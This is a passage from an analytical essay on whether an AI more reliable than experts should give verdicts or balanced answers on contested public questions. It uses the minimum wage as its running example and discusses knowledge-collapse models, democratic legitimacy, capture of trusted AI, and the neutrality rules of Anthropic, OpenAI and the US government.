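The dilemma is less severe if people can report a possible mistake by the AI while still following its answer. A radiologist can read a scan and write down a conclusion before looking at the AI's. If the two disagree, the radiologist follows the AI and asks a colleague to investigate. This takes time, but it doesn't add the errors in the table, because the radiologist's doubts don't change the diagnosis until someone has checked them. Reading the scan first also keeps the radiologist in practice. This isn't possible in an emergency, but there is usually time for it in disputes about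 economic policy. An economist who thinks the AI is wrong about the minimum wage can publish the objection and still tell a legislator that the AI is more likely to be right.

### What a community loses when everyone asks the same AI

Several people checking independently can find a mistake that each of them would probably miss. Suppose an influential minimum-wage study contains a flaw, and each of ten economists has a 20% chance of noticing it. If they read the study independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose an AI has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, three times that of any one economist. If all ten ask the AI instead of reading the study, the chance that anyone finds the flaw falls to 60%. If they read the study and also ask the AI, it rises to about 96%.

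Real economists share training and assumptions, so ten of them would catch fewer flaws than ten independent checkers. They will also report flaws that aren't there, but a profession can tolerate some false alarms because its members can investigate each one before changing their minds. The example shows why a person who is much worse than the AI can still be a useful checker, as long as their mistakes differ from the AI's. Such a checker is most useful when the flaw is in the AI's own analysis, because an AI that has overlooked a problem once is likely to overlook it again.

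*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back. In this model, replacing specialized local systems with one global system worsens learning about at least one subject. Marchal and colleagues worry that people will come to frame problems and evaluate evidence in the same few ways if most of them rely on AI systems trained on overlapping data.

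In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghafouri (2025) accepts that AI makes work within a field more alike but thinks this could help people combine ideas from different fields. For instance, if AI describes labor economics and epidemiology in similar terms, an economist may find it easier to borrow a method for tracing the spread of disease. Ghafouri expects this benefit only where people question and rework what the AI gives them, which is the same habit that surrender weakens.

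### How knowledge could collapse

The term "knowledge collapse" comes from Peterson, whose definition *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes: a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use it for something more drastic, the disappearance of a community's general knowledge. They show how this could happen even if the AI's advice is accurate and everyone acts sensibly:

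1. Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how stocks differ from bonds, and knowledge of one's own case, such as when one plans to retire. In the model, the second is useless without the first.
2. People who study a problem learn about their own case and also add a little to general knowledge. They ignore this second benefit when deciding how much to study, because nearly all of it goes to others.
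3. AI gives people good advice about their own case, so they gain less from studying and do less of it.
4. General knowledge then shrinks, because people add less to it while the world keeps changing and making some of it obsolete.
5. With less general knowledge, people get less out of each hour of study, so they study even less.

The fourth step has a simple formula. Let X be the precision of general knowledge (how narrowly it pins down the truth), S the amount that people's studying adds in one period, and D the amount of change in the world. The precision in the next period, X′, is given by

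1/X′ = 1/(X + S) + D.

If D is 0.5 and S is 1, precision stays at 1, because 1/2 + 0.5 = 1. If AI then halves how much people study, so that S falls to 0.5, precision drops to 0.86 in the next period and eventually settles at about 0.78. These figures leave out the fifth step, in which the loss of general knowledge reduces studying further and precision falls again.

Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% drop in the return to effort makes people cut their effort by about a third. If people respond less strongly, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If they respond more strongly, general knowledge shrinks to nothing once it falls below a tipping point. More accurate AI raises that tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however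 much it started with.

In both cases, people's welfare first rises as the AI becomes more accurate and then falls. It approaches zero when the AI is extremely accurate, because people have excellent advice about their own situations but no longer know enough to use it. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, describes a remedy in which such AI is temporarily banned while people rebuild general knowledge, and its accuracy is then permanently limited.

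Limiting an AI's accuracy resembles neutrality, since an AI that gives a balanced answer also tells people less than it could. But in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the harmful advice concerns a person's own case, while an answer about how minimum wages affect jobs is general knowledge. They find that better sharing of general knowledge always makes people better off, partly because it makes their own studying more worthwhile. A café owner who understands what usually happens after a wage rise has more reason to look into their own town. The model therefore implies that asking an AI "Should I hire another cook?" puts the owner's skills at greater risk than asking whether minimum wages cost jobs.

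However, in the basic version of the model, AI discovers no general knowledge, whereas an AI more reliable than the experts presumably would. In an extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. General knowledge then never disappears completely, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. The model also leaves out people who earn a living by producing general knowledge, such as economists. If AI answered economists' questions better than they could, universities might train fewer of them. Balanced answers wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could still do the research even if it kept its conclusions from the public.

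### Is knowledge collapsing?

Nobody has measured how much people cut back their own learning as AI improves, which Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the model's crucial unknown. The amount probably varies, since a doctor has to complete years of training however good the AI is, while a hobbyist can stop learning at any time. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical people who make one choice and are then replaced, with no overlap between generations. Real communities have older members who learned before AI and can teach younger ones, although this helps only as long as someone keeps learning from them.

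The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the reasoning may have moved to private chats rather than disappeared. But other programmers can't learn from an explanation in someone's private chat unless an AI company trains on it and passes it on. Kallel and El Louadi also cite studies in which AI helped customer-service agents and professional writers work faster. If people spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn, general knowledge could grow.

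People can also prevent a collapse by returning to their own learning when the AI is wrong. In Rogers' paradox, an older puzzle from the study of cultural evolution, copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but as more people copy, fewer keep track of a changing world, and the population ends up no better off than if everyone had learned alone. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can also learn from an AI. In them, the paradox persists unless people who copy a wrong answer can override the AI and learn for themselves.

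To do so, they have to discover that the answer was wrong. A programmer finds out when the code crashes, but a voter who accepts a wrong answer about the minimum wage may never find out. This safeguard is therefore weakest on contested questions.

### Reliable answers and reasons

A community could also keep all its true beliefs but stop understanding why they are true. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between information from a reliable source and knowledge whose basis a person understands. On Hila's account, language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but they have no reflective justification of their own. The more reliable the models are, the less reason people have to understand things themselves. Hila concludes that large-scale reliance on them would erode the standards by which communities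 justify their beliefs.

This argument gets stronger as AI improves, unlike the argument from fallibility. But one of its premises, that AI passes on what people have already justified, no longer always holds. GPT-6 Astra, for example, corrected physicists' solutions to their own problems. The physicists could recheck their work and see why the AI was right, so the correction added to what people understood. If they hadn't been able to follow it, they would have had a reliable answer that no one could give the reasons for. That would be worse than the situation Hila describes, in which at least someone once understood the basis for the answer.

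Hila argues that people should evaluate a claim or, if they can't, the reliability of its source, but that this duty applies only within their own areas of competence. An economist who accepts the AI's estimate of job losses without examining it has failed in this duty, but a nurse who does the same hasn't. This is a reason to maintain economists' skills, but a weak reason to withhold the estimate from the nurse.

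Marchal and colleagues want AI to help people examine the claims it makes. Their proposal includes an audit trail showing the evidence behind a conclusion, the weight the AI gave to conflicting findings, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. An economist could then learn, for example, that the AI would change its estimate if workers were leaving the state because of the wage rise, and could check whether they are. A balanced answer gives the economist less to test because it contains no conclusion that evidence could overturn.

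### Chess, Go and mathematics

A superior machine's verdicts do not always destroy human skill. Chess engines give very blunt verdicts, a number showing who is ahead and the move the engine ranks highest, yet chess is thriving. In Go, a 2023 analysis by Minkyu Shin and colleagues of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 found that players made better decisions and played new moves more often after programs surpassed humans.

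People can even learn ideas that a machine discovered on its own. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters first attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions. But the sample was very small, and the researchers had first selected concepts that another program could learn, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can learn AlphaZero's harder-to-teach concepts.

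Chess and Go players have several advantages over people who ask an AI about economic policy. They soon learn whether a move worked, because they lose the game if it didn't. They can replay a position against the engine as often as they like, trying their own ideas to see how they fail. The rules of competition also forbid using the engine, so a player who had simply deferred to it at home would play badly from the first round.

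Mathematicians share some of these advantages. They can go through a proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis, step by step, and test their understanding by using its methods on another problem. But they have no tournaments that require them to work without AI, and a program such as Lean can certify a proof that no one has understood. Whether mathematicians keep their skills will therefore depend more on what they want from a proof than on whether they can trust it, because someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can stop once the proof is certified.

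For the minimum wage, the first advantage is missing, but the others could be partly recreated. Economists can ask an AI to repeat its analysis with their preferred comparison and see what changes. Universities can examine students without AI. People who know they will have to work unaided have a reason to learn from the AI's verdict as well as accept it.

### Do balanced answers keep people in practice?

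A defender of neutrality can argue that balanced answers make people do some of the reasoning themselves. Withholding verdicts would then be worth some loss of accuracy now, because people would be better able to catch the AI's mistakes later. This argument for neutrality in a superior AI is better than most because it doesn't assume that people judge as well as the AI does. But it depends on a prediction about learning that the studies so far don't confirm.

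A balanced answer leaves out less work than it seems to. The AI has already found the studies, chosen which ones matter and summarized their methods, so the user practices only the last step, and only if they take it. Balanced answers also lack the feedback that a reliable verdict can give. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they learned how each question came out. (Shaw and Nave added payments at the same time, so their experiment can't show how much the feedback did by itself.)

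The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to supporting balanced answers, because people judged claims more accurately after questioning advisers on both sides. But it measured their accuracy with the advisers' help, so it doesn't show whether they became better at judging claims on their own.

Researchers could test the prediction even for questions that never resolve. They could randomly assign people to spend several months using an AI that gives balanced answers, verdicts with reasons, or verdicts with reasons only after the user has recorded a judgment. Then they could take the AI away and ask everyone to review new studies containing planted errors, such as a faulty comparison in a minimum wage study. The researchers could score these reviews without knowing the true effect of the minimum wage. If the people who had received balanced answers found the most errors,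 that would support neutrality however reliable the AI's verdicts were. If people who had received verdicts did equally well, this argument for withholding them would fail.

Even if balanced answers did keep people in practice, they would be an inefficient way to do it. Most people who ask about the minimum wage will never check an economist's work, and they would all have to do without the AI's best estimate so that a few could keep their skills. A hospital that worries about its doctors' skills can have them perform one colonoscopy in five without AI. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. For economists, one might be a seminar in which they have to find the flaw in a study before anyone can ask the AI. Schools have the strongest reason to have everyone practice, because nobody knows yet which students will later check AI's work.

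## Why being right does not give an AI the right to settle public questions

If an AI were never wrong about facts and everyone knew it, the argument from fallibility would no longer apply, because users would have no factual mistakes to catch. The arguments from political legitimacy and mass influence would still apply, because they concern who decides public questions, and a ruler may know the facts without having the legitimate authority to rule.

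### Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

The philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) lists the three premises on which, in his view, the case for epistocracy typically rests:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers, or find them more reliably, than others.
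3. This greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

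Estlund thinks the basis for authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one race may rule another, don't qualify, but many mistaken views do. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that Catholic doctrine justifies coercing atheists. Likewise, in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argues that economists can't claim authority over people who could reasonably doubt that economists decide better.

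The economist Bryan Caplan answered Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). Caplan finds "because I know best" a much better reason for obedience than "because there are more of us," and suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. But Estlund doesn't justify democracy by numbers alone. If a fair procedure were enough, he says, countries could flip a coin and save the cost of elections. He compares elections to jury trials, whose verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. Elections also tend somewhat to produce good decisions, and they don't require anyone to accept that a particular group of citizens is wiser than they are.

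This view would be harder to defend if an AI had been right about every checkable question for decades, because doubting it on such questions might no longer be reasonable. But laws also depend on judgments about what is fair, and even a perfect record of correct predictions would not show that an AI is good at those. Reliability could therefore make an AI's factual expertise acceptable to every reasonable person without giving it the right to make law.

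### Influence without command

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. An AI that tells a voter how many jobs a minimum wage increase will eliminate isn't giving a command, and the voter can ignore it. Estlund also allows people to form their own opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best, even sources that others wouldn't accept. His objection would therefore count against letting an AI set the minimum wage by itself, but not against letting it give verdicts on disputed facts.

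The philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund gives a further reason to favor informing people. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, explains that Brennan thinks uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. On this argument, epistocrats need to show only that incompetent voters don't deserve power, not that experts do. An AI that answered everyone's factual questions correctly would reduce the number of uninformed voters without taking away anyone's vote.

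However, a source that enough voters follow can decide an outcome without commanding anyone. Suppose that in a referendum on the minimum wage, a fifth of voters follow the same AI and vote the same way. Their side then needs only 38% of the remaining votes to win, just as if the AI had cast a fifth of the ballots itself.

This example assumes that the AI's followers all draw the same conclusion from its answer. They probably would if it told them how to vote, but if it only estimated the job losses, some would vote for the rise and others against it because they care about different things. A factual verdict therefore gives an AI less power over the result than a recommendation does. Someone who loses a referendum because other voters had an accurate estimate can't complain that they had no say. Newspapers and unions also influence votes, often with worse information.

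Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, show how much of democracy's value has nothing to do with accuracy. They name six goods that democracy provides:

- equal standing among citizens
- control over those who hold power
- a chance to take part in public life
- peaceful settlement of conflicting interests
- changes of mind through contact with opponents
- better decisions, by drawing on what many people know

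Only the last of these standards is mainly about getting answers right. Lazar and Manuali apply them to experiments in which language models summarized public comments, drafted compromise statements or predicted how individuals would vote. In one experiment, 84% of participants thought a statement the system assigned them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally." But even a model that predicted everyone's vote perfectly would give people no part in politics and no chance to change their minds by meeting opponents.

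Lazar and Manuali also ask why the losing side should accept such a model's decision. Anyone can understand a majority vote and check the count. People who lose because of a language model's output can't inspect how it reached its decision or be sure that nobody tampered with it. This problem would remain even if the decision were the best one, because the losers couldn't tell that it was.

They conclude that language models should stay out of formal decisions but could help in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and argue with one another. For example, they think models might one day help citizens find their way through government information or counter conspiracy theories. A voter's question about the minimum wage belongs to this informal sphere, so their argument gives little support for withholding the answer.

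### What a perfect employment estimate leaves open

Suppose 1,000 full-time workers earn $7.25 an hour, and the AI knows for certain that a rise to $9 will eliminate 24 of their jobs. Over a year of 2,000 working hours, the 976 who keep their jobs gain $3,500 each, or about $3.4 million in total. If the other 24 find no new work, they lose $14,500 each, or about $350,000 in total. The workers' total gains are almost ten times their total losses.

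Someone who thinks a dollar lost by a person who becomes unemployed matters five times as much as a dollar gained by a person still in work should conclude that the wage rise is worth it, but someone who thinks it matters fifteen times as much should conclude that it isn't. They agree on every fact, so a better estimate of the job losses won't resolve their disagreement. The calculation also leaves out the higher prices and lower profits that pay for the raises, and they would have to decide how much those matter too.

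Values also affect how an AI presents facts. It can truthfully begin with the 976 workers who get a raise, the 24 who lose their jobs, the effect on prices, or the teenagers whom nobody will hire next year. No finding about the labor market shows which effect belongs first. In *Machine Advisors* (2024), Špecián argues that nobody should judge an adviser by accuracy alone, because advice also involves deciding what to emphasize and how to frame it. A balanced answer involves the same decisions.

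A word that sounds factual can contain a value judgment. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, argues that the phrase "killer vaccine" would mislead even if COVID-19 vaccines had caused some of the deaths reported after vaccination, because it applies a standard of safety that people hardly use for anything else. European regulators received reports of about one death for every 100,000 doses, and those reports don't show that the vaccine caused the deaths. "Safe" also assumes a standard, though a far more common one. An AI that knew the exact risk would still have to choose how much risk counts as safe.

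Current chatbots seem to make political judgments on policy questions without being asked. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question described it as already in place, but only about 34% when it described the same trade-off as a new proposal. How strongly to prefer existing arrangements is a political question on which conservatives and reformers have long disagreed, though there may be good reasons for some preference, since change can be disruptive.

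Whether a wage rise is "worth it" depends on values as well as facts, so an AI has good reason not to present the answer as something the evidence has shown. This doesn't justify withholding the figure of 24 jobs, because voters need it to weigh the lost jobs against the raises, whatever their values are.

### A trusted AI is worth capturing

People who have learned that an AI is nearly always right will believe it when it is wrong, which makes the AI valuable to anyone who can change its answers. In *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True* (2023), Bailey and Schneider warn that an authoritarian regime or irresponsible company could build a model that follows an ideological line and spreads disinformation. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says the worst case is a world in which one or a few entities control the language models everyone uses and can therefore filter what people learn.

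Whoever captured such a system could use it to persuade people of falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,724 Americans, on whether the persuasive power of language models favors truth over falsehood. The models could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

A company with a reputation for accuracy has more to lose by cheating. But it may also have more to gain. Cheating pays if the gain is greater than the business the company would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If slanting one answer would be worth $50 million and getting caught would lose the company $10 billion in business, cheating pays when the chance of getting caught is below 0.5%. A better reputation raises both amounts, and if both double, the threshold stays at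 0.5%. So greater reliability doesn't automatically make cheating more attractive.

But the chance of getting caught depends on the question. If a company skewed its AI's forecast of next month's employment, people would notice within weeks. If it skewed only the AI's answers about how minimum wages affect employment, the AI's record on checkable questions would not suffer. Anyone who wanted to exploit an AI's reputation would therefore leave the checkable answers alone and distort those on contested questions, where political influence is also worth most. The threat of lost business also may not deter a government that forces a company to change an answer.

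Owners of AI companies don't always get the answers they would like from their chatbots. Elon Musk claimed that Renée Good, whom an immigration agent killed in Minnesota in January 2026, had "tried to run people over." When someone asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, whether video of the shooting supported this, its answer contradicted him and matched those of mainstream news organizations and other chatbots, according to Mewayz's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence*. Yet Grok gave that answer only because nobody had changed it. In May 2025, xAI had admitted that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization to make it give a particular response on a political topic.

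This argument for restraint can grow stronger as AI improves. If an AI never gives verdicts on contested questions, people don't get used to following them, and whoever captures the AI gains less, though they can still slant its balanced answers or drop the neutrality policy. Outsiders may also detect a slanted verdict more easily than a slanted summary. If an AI's estimate falls from 70% to 40% in the week before a referendum, and nobody has published a new study, journalists will ask why. They are less likely to notice that a paragraph has been cut from a literature survey. The danger of capture is therefore a strong reason to have rival systems and outside monitoring. Where both exist, it is a weaker reason to withhold verdicts.

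### When reliable AIs disagree

Real AIs will sometimes disagree about facts because, unlike infallible ones, they make mistakes. If two AIs are each right 95% of the time on yes/no questions and make mistakes independently, they will disagree on 9.5% of those questions. If each is right only 75% of the time on contested questions, they will disagree on 37.5% of those. Their track records can't settle these disagreements, because each AI is as likely to be right as the other.

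A political campaign that wants to deny a true claim can ask five AIs that take positions on disputed facts and quote whichever one agrees with it. If each AI is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is 76%. At 95% reliability, it is still 23%. Real models would disagree less often, because they share many errors. When one of the five is wrong, the campaign could truthfully tell voters that an AI with an excellent record supports its position.

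Voters might also choose AIs by party. Bailey and Schneider recall that when Musk announced "TruthGPT" in 2023, his interviewer, Tucker Carlson, suggested it as a search engine for the Republican Party. They fear an internet full of chatbots that each claim a monopoly on truth. If each party's voters follow a different AI, the AIs can become more reliable without bringing the parties closer on the questions that divide them.

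Somebody would then have to decide which AI the public should believe, which brings back the problem of rule by experts, or epistocracy. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to it: people reasonably disagree about who is epistemically superior, and those who are superior may have biases that make their political decisions worse. Both apply to an official AI. A government agency could pick the system with the best forecasting record, but the losing party could reasonably reply that a system good at forecasting employment may not be good at working out how a law affected it. The party could also suspect that the agency had looked at the systems' answers on taxes before choosing.

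Špecián suggests a better use of rival AIs in elected assemblies. They could advise the members, debate one another and write dissenting opinions. The members would then deliberate and vote. Someone could ask whether two AIs disagree about the number of jobs lost or only about whether the loss is "noticeable." An assembly can vote on what counts as noticeable, but voting can't settle how many jobs are lost. It still has to decide what to do while that number is uncertain, and its members have to answer to voters for the decision.

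### Williams on language models and expert consensus

There is also a political case for AI systems that tell people what is true. The philosopher Dan Williams calls language models a "technocratising force" in his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (Conspicuous Cognition, March 2026). He says social media moved power from experts and gatekeepers to the masses, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams thinks they may do this better than human experts can, because they can quickly draw on encyclopedic knowledge to answer each person's question.

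The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya notes that Williams compares this to the journalist Walter Lippmann's proposal, made about a century ago, for "intelligence bureaus" that would establish the facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. Williams also builds on Dylan Matthews's argument that language models push people's "senses of reality closer together," whereas social media drove them apart. If Matthews is right, verdicts could help democracy, because people who agree on how many jobs a law eliminates can spend their time arguing about whether it is fair.

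The way developers build chatbots makes the effect plausible. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* explains that training favors one safe, helpful reply over many possible ones, and that web search pulls answers toward journals, major newspapers and government reports. Users have to work to get a model to cast doubt on climate change. But there is little evidence yet of how this affects public opinion. Kotran (2026) answers the question in the title *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* with "Definitely maybe." Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) mentions a Financial Times article with some supporting survey data, but contrasts it with reports of "AI psychosis," in which chatbots seem to feed people's delusions.

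The same influence carries risks. Experts have biases, and an AI that repeats their views would spread their mistakes to people who once heard several opinions. Lippmann's plan was openly elitist, and people who already distrust experts may come to see chatbots as spokesmen for them.

Williams's argument also fits today's AI better than an AI that is more reliable than the experts and sometimes contradicts them. People might still converge on such an AI's answers, and those answers might more often be true, but people would be relying on a single machine that the experts disagree with.

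*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that competition is more promising among knowledge intermediaries, its term for those who carry information from researchers to the public, such as journalists, podcasters and civic groups. It distinguishes internal trust, which experts have in one another's results, from external trust, which the public has in experts. A union member and a café owner may both need to know how a wage rise affects jobs, but they have different worries and trust different people. A local reporter who knows those worries can address them, and a rival can point out the reporter's mistakes. The paper accepts AI as one of these intermediaries, but not as the judge of the others.

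The paper acknowledges that this arrangement has a "symmetry problem," since people who spread falsehoods can earn trust in the same ways, and that open debate can lead a majority to give up a true belief for a false one. So it doesn't show that human rivalry would get facts right more often than a highly reliable AI. It is also mainly about AI that deletes or hides what people say, which an AI doesn't do by answering a question. If a chatbot tells the café owner that 24 jobs in 1,000 will be lost, the reporter can still print an economist's objection the next morning.

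## Ways of answering between neutrality and a verdict

An AI that has an estimate of how many jobs a wage rise would eliminate can withhold the estimate or state it flatly. It can also report what experts think, give a probability, or state a conclusion along with the best case against it. These intermediate answers require different kinds of reliability, so an AI may be good enough for one long before it is good enough for another.

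### Five answers about the same wage rise

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $9 would cost jobs. The figures in the sample answers below are invented. The most cautious is a balanced answer:

> Some economists find almost no job losses from increases of this size, and others find modest ones. They disagree mainly about which jobs to count and which places to compare.

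The user learns what the dispute is about and what to ask next, but not whether the evidence leans one way. The AI can give this answer without judging between Dube and Neumark, but it has to know the literature well. If it can't tell a careful study from a careless one, it will give them equal space, and few users will notice.

A second possibility is to report expert opinion:

> In a recent survey, 55% of labor economists expected no noticeable job losses, 25% expected some, and 20% were unsure.

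Reporting a survey of experts tells the user where specialists stand, and anyone can look the survey up. The result may depend on who counts as an expert, since economists in general could split differently from the few who have published on minimum wages. The AI only has to be reliable enough to report the survey accurately. But if its own analysis points to job losses of 4%, reporting the survey alone gives the user a misleading impression. As AI becomes more reliable than the experts, this kind of answer leaves out more of what the AI could tell the user.

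The AI could give a calibrated probability instead:

> There is a 70% chance that the rise would eliminate less than 1% of low-wage jobs.

Now the user knows how strong the AI thinks the evidence is. But people may hear "70%" as "yes," and the choice of cutoff can also mislead them. The same AI might put a 55% chance on a loss of more than 0.5%, which is consistent with its first statement but sounds more worrying. A range avoids this problem. The AI could give a central estimate of a 0.6% loss, with a 90% chance that the result falls between a gain of 0.5% and a loss of 3.5%. This answer requires the AI to be calibrated, which it can be without being better than the experts, as long as it stays closer to 50% when it knows less. On the minimum wage, however, nobody can check its calibration directly.

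A verdict with reasons and the strongest objection might read:

> The increase would probably eliminate few jobs. Low-wage employment changed little after most past state increases, perhaps because many employers have some power over wages. The strongest objection is that the estimated losses grow when analysts give California and New York less weight.

Giving a verdict with an objection to it offers the user both a conclusion and a starting point for challenging it. But the AI chooses the objection, and a weak one would make the verdict look stronger than it is. Developers could test for this by asking economists who disagree with the verdict whether they would have made the same objection. The verdict also has to be right more often than users would be after reading a balanced answer. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the break-even point was about 70%.

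Finally, an AI could openly contradict the experts:

> Most labor economists expect almost no job losses here, but this analysis predicts a loss of about 4%. The difference comes from closures of small restaurants, which many studies miss. If payroll records show no extra closures after similar increases elsewhere, the estimate falls to 1%.

Of the five answers, only this one can teach the public something that most experts don't believe, but a malfunctioning AI might also produce it. If users can judge the answer only by the AI's record, the AI should give it only if it is usually right when it disagrees with the experts. The requirement is lower for readers who can check the AI's explanation. Economists can look at the payroll records, much as the physicists rechecked their solutions when GPT-6 Astra contradicted them. The café owner can't, so an AI needs a stronger record to give this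 answer to the owner than to economists.

An AI could also combine these five approaches. For example, it could report the survey, add its own probability and explain why the two differ, so that the user sees both opinions and knows whose they are.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, gives the most detailed guidance from a developer on these choices. On political questions, Claude should err on the side of balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent multiple perspectives. It should also be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society.

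These passages favor a balanced answer about the minimum wage, but others favor a verdict. Under those, Claude should aim for calibrated confidence even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Askell and colleagues call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and count them as a breach of honesty.

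The two sets of passages are compatible if Claude distinguishes between what it volunteers and what it says when someone asks. It can honestly keep an opinion to itself, so it can give a balanced answer to a general question or openly decline to give its view. But it may not give a vague answer to hide that it has one. The constitution doesn't settle whether an estimate of job losses is a political opinion, which Claude should usually hold back, or a factual judgment, which it should share if the user would want it.

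Askell and colleagues also accept that people can depend on an AI in a healthy way, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if their trust responds to the AI's reliability. This could support a rule that Claude should give more verdicts as evidence of its reliability grows, but the constitution contains no such rule.

### The OpenAI Model Spec

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, distinguishes between types of question (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the assistant should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should give relevant context without taking a stance. Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality."

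OpenAI says that if a topic has several significant perspectives, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and give the perspectives attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support." These two measures usually agree as long as experts are the best judges of the evidence. But an AI might find strong evidence for a position that few experts accept, and OpenAI doesn't say which measure should then count for more.

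One of OpenAI's sample questions is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer mentions that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that opponents think they could discourage investment. It doesn't estimate how much, although that is an empirical question. In the same document, OpenAI treats deliberately withholding information as lying by omission if the information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An AI with good evidence about the effect on investment would have trouble following both the sample answer and the honesty rule.

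OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new guidance on teenage users, false premises and the assistant's own limits, and some smaller edits, but no change to the neutrality rules.

### The US government's rule

The main US rule applies to language models that federal agencies buy and implements the July 2025 order on "ideologically neutral" AI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, requires agencies to write two principles into their contracts. *Truth-seeking* means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means it must not manipulate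 its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas." Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

Read literally, the principles don't require epistemic neutrality. A 70% estimate with an explanation of the uncertainty would satisfy the first principle and needn't violate the second. Enforcement could still push vendors toward balanced answers. Vendors must give users a way to report answers that violate the principles, and an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A model that predicts few job losses from a wage rise is more likely to draw complaints than one that only lists the positions.

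### Would any of these policies change as AI improves?

None of the three documents sets a condition under which a model should move from balanced answers to verdicts. Askell and colleagues expect the constitution to change in important ways, and they expect to give Claude more latitude for independent judgment as tools for verification and sharing context develop. But that passage is about actions, such as what Claude should do if it discovers fraud during a task. They also foresee AIs having "stronger epistemic advantages" over humans, and conclude that the line between legitimate influence and manipulation will matter more.

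OpenAI's neutrality rules have no provision for models becoming more reliable. Their main justification is that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity," and that reason would still apply if the models stopped making mistakes. The government memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it, so that policy could end even if the models hadn't changed.

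In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued that society could hold AI to more precise standards of truthfulness than it holds people to, and raise those standards over time. They suggested that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods," statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. As systems improve, they can recognize more falsehoods, so the same rule becomes stricter. But the rule doesn't require an AI to assert anything, so an AI could satisfy it by always giving balanced answers, however reliable it became.

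### Alexander's proposal to use forecasts as opinions

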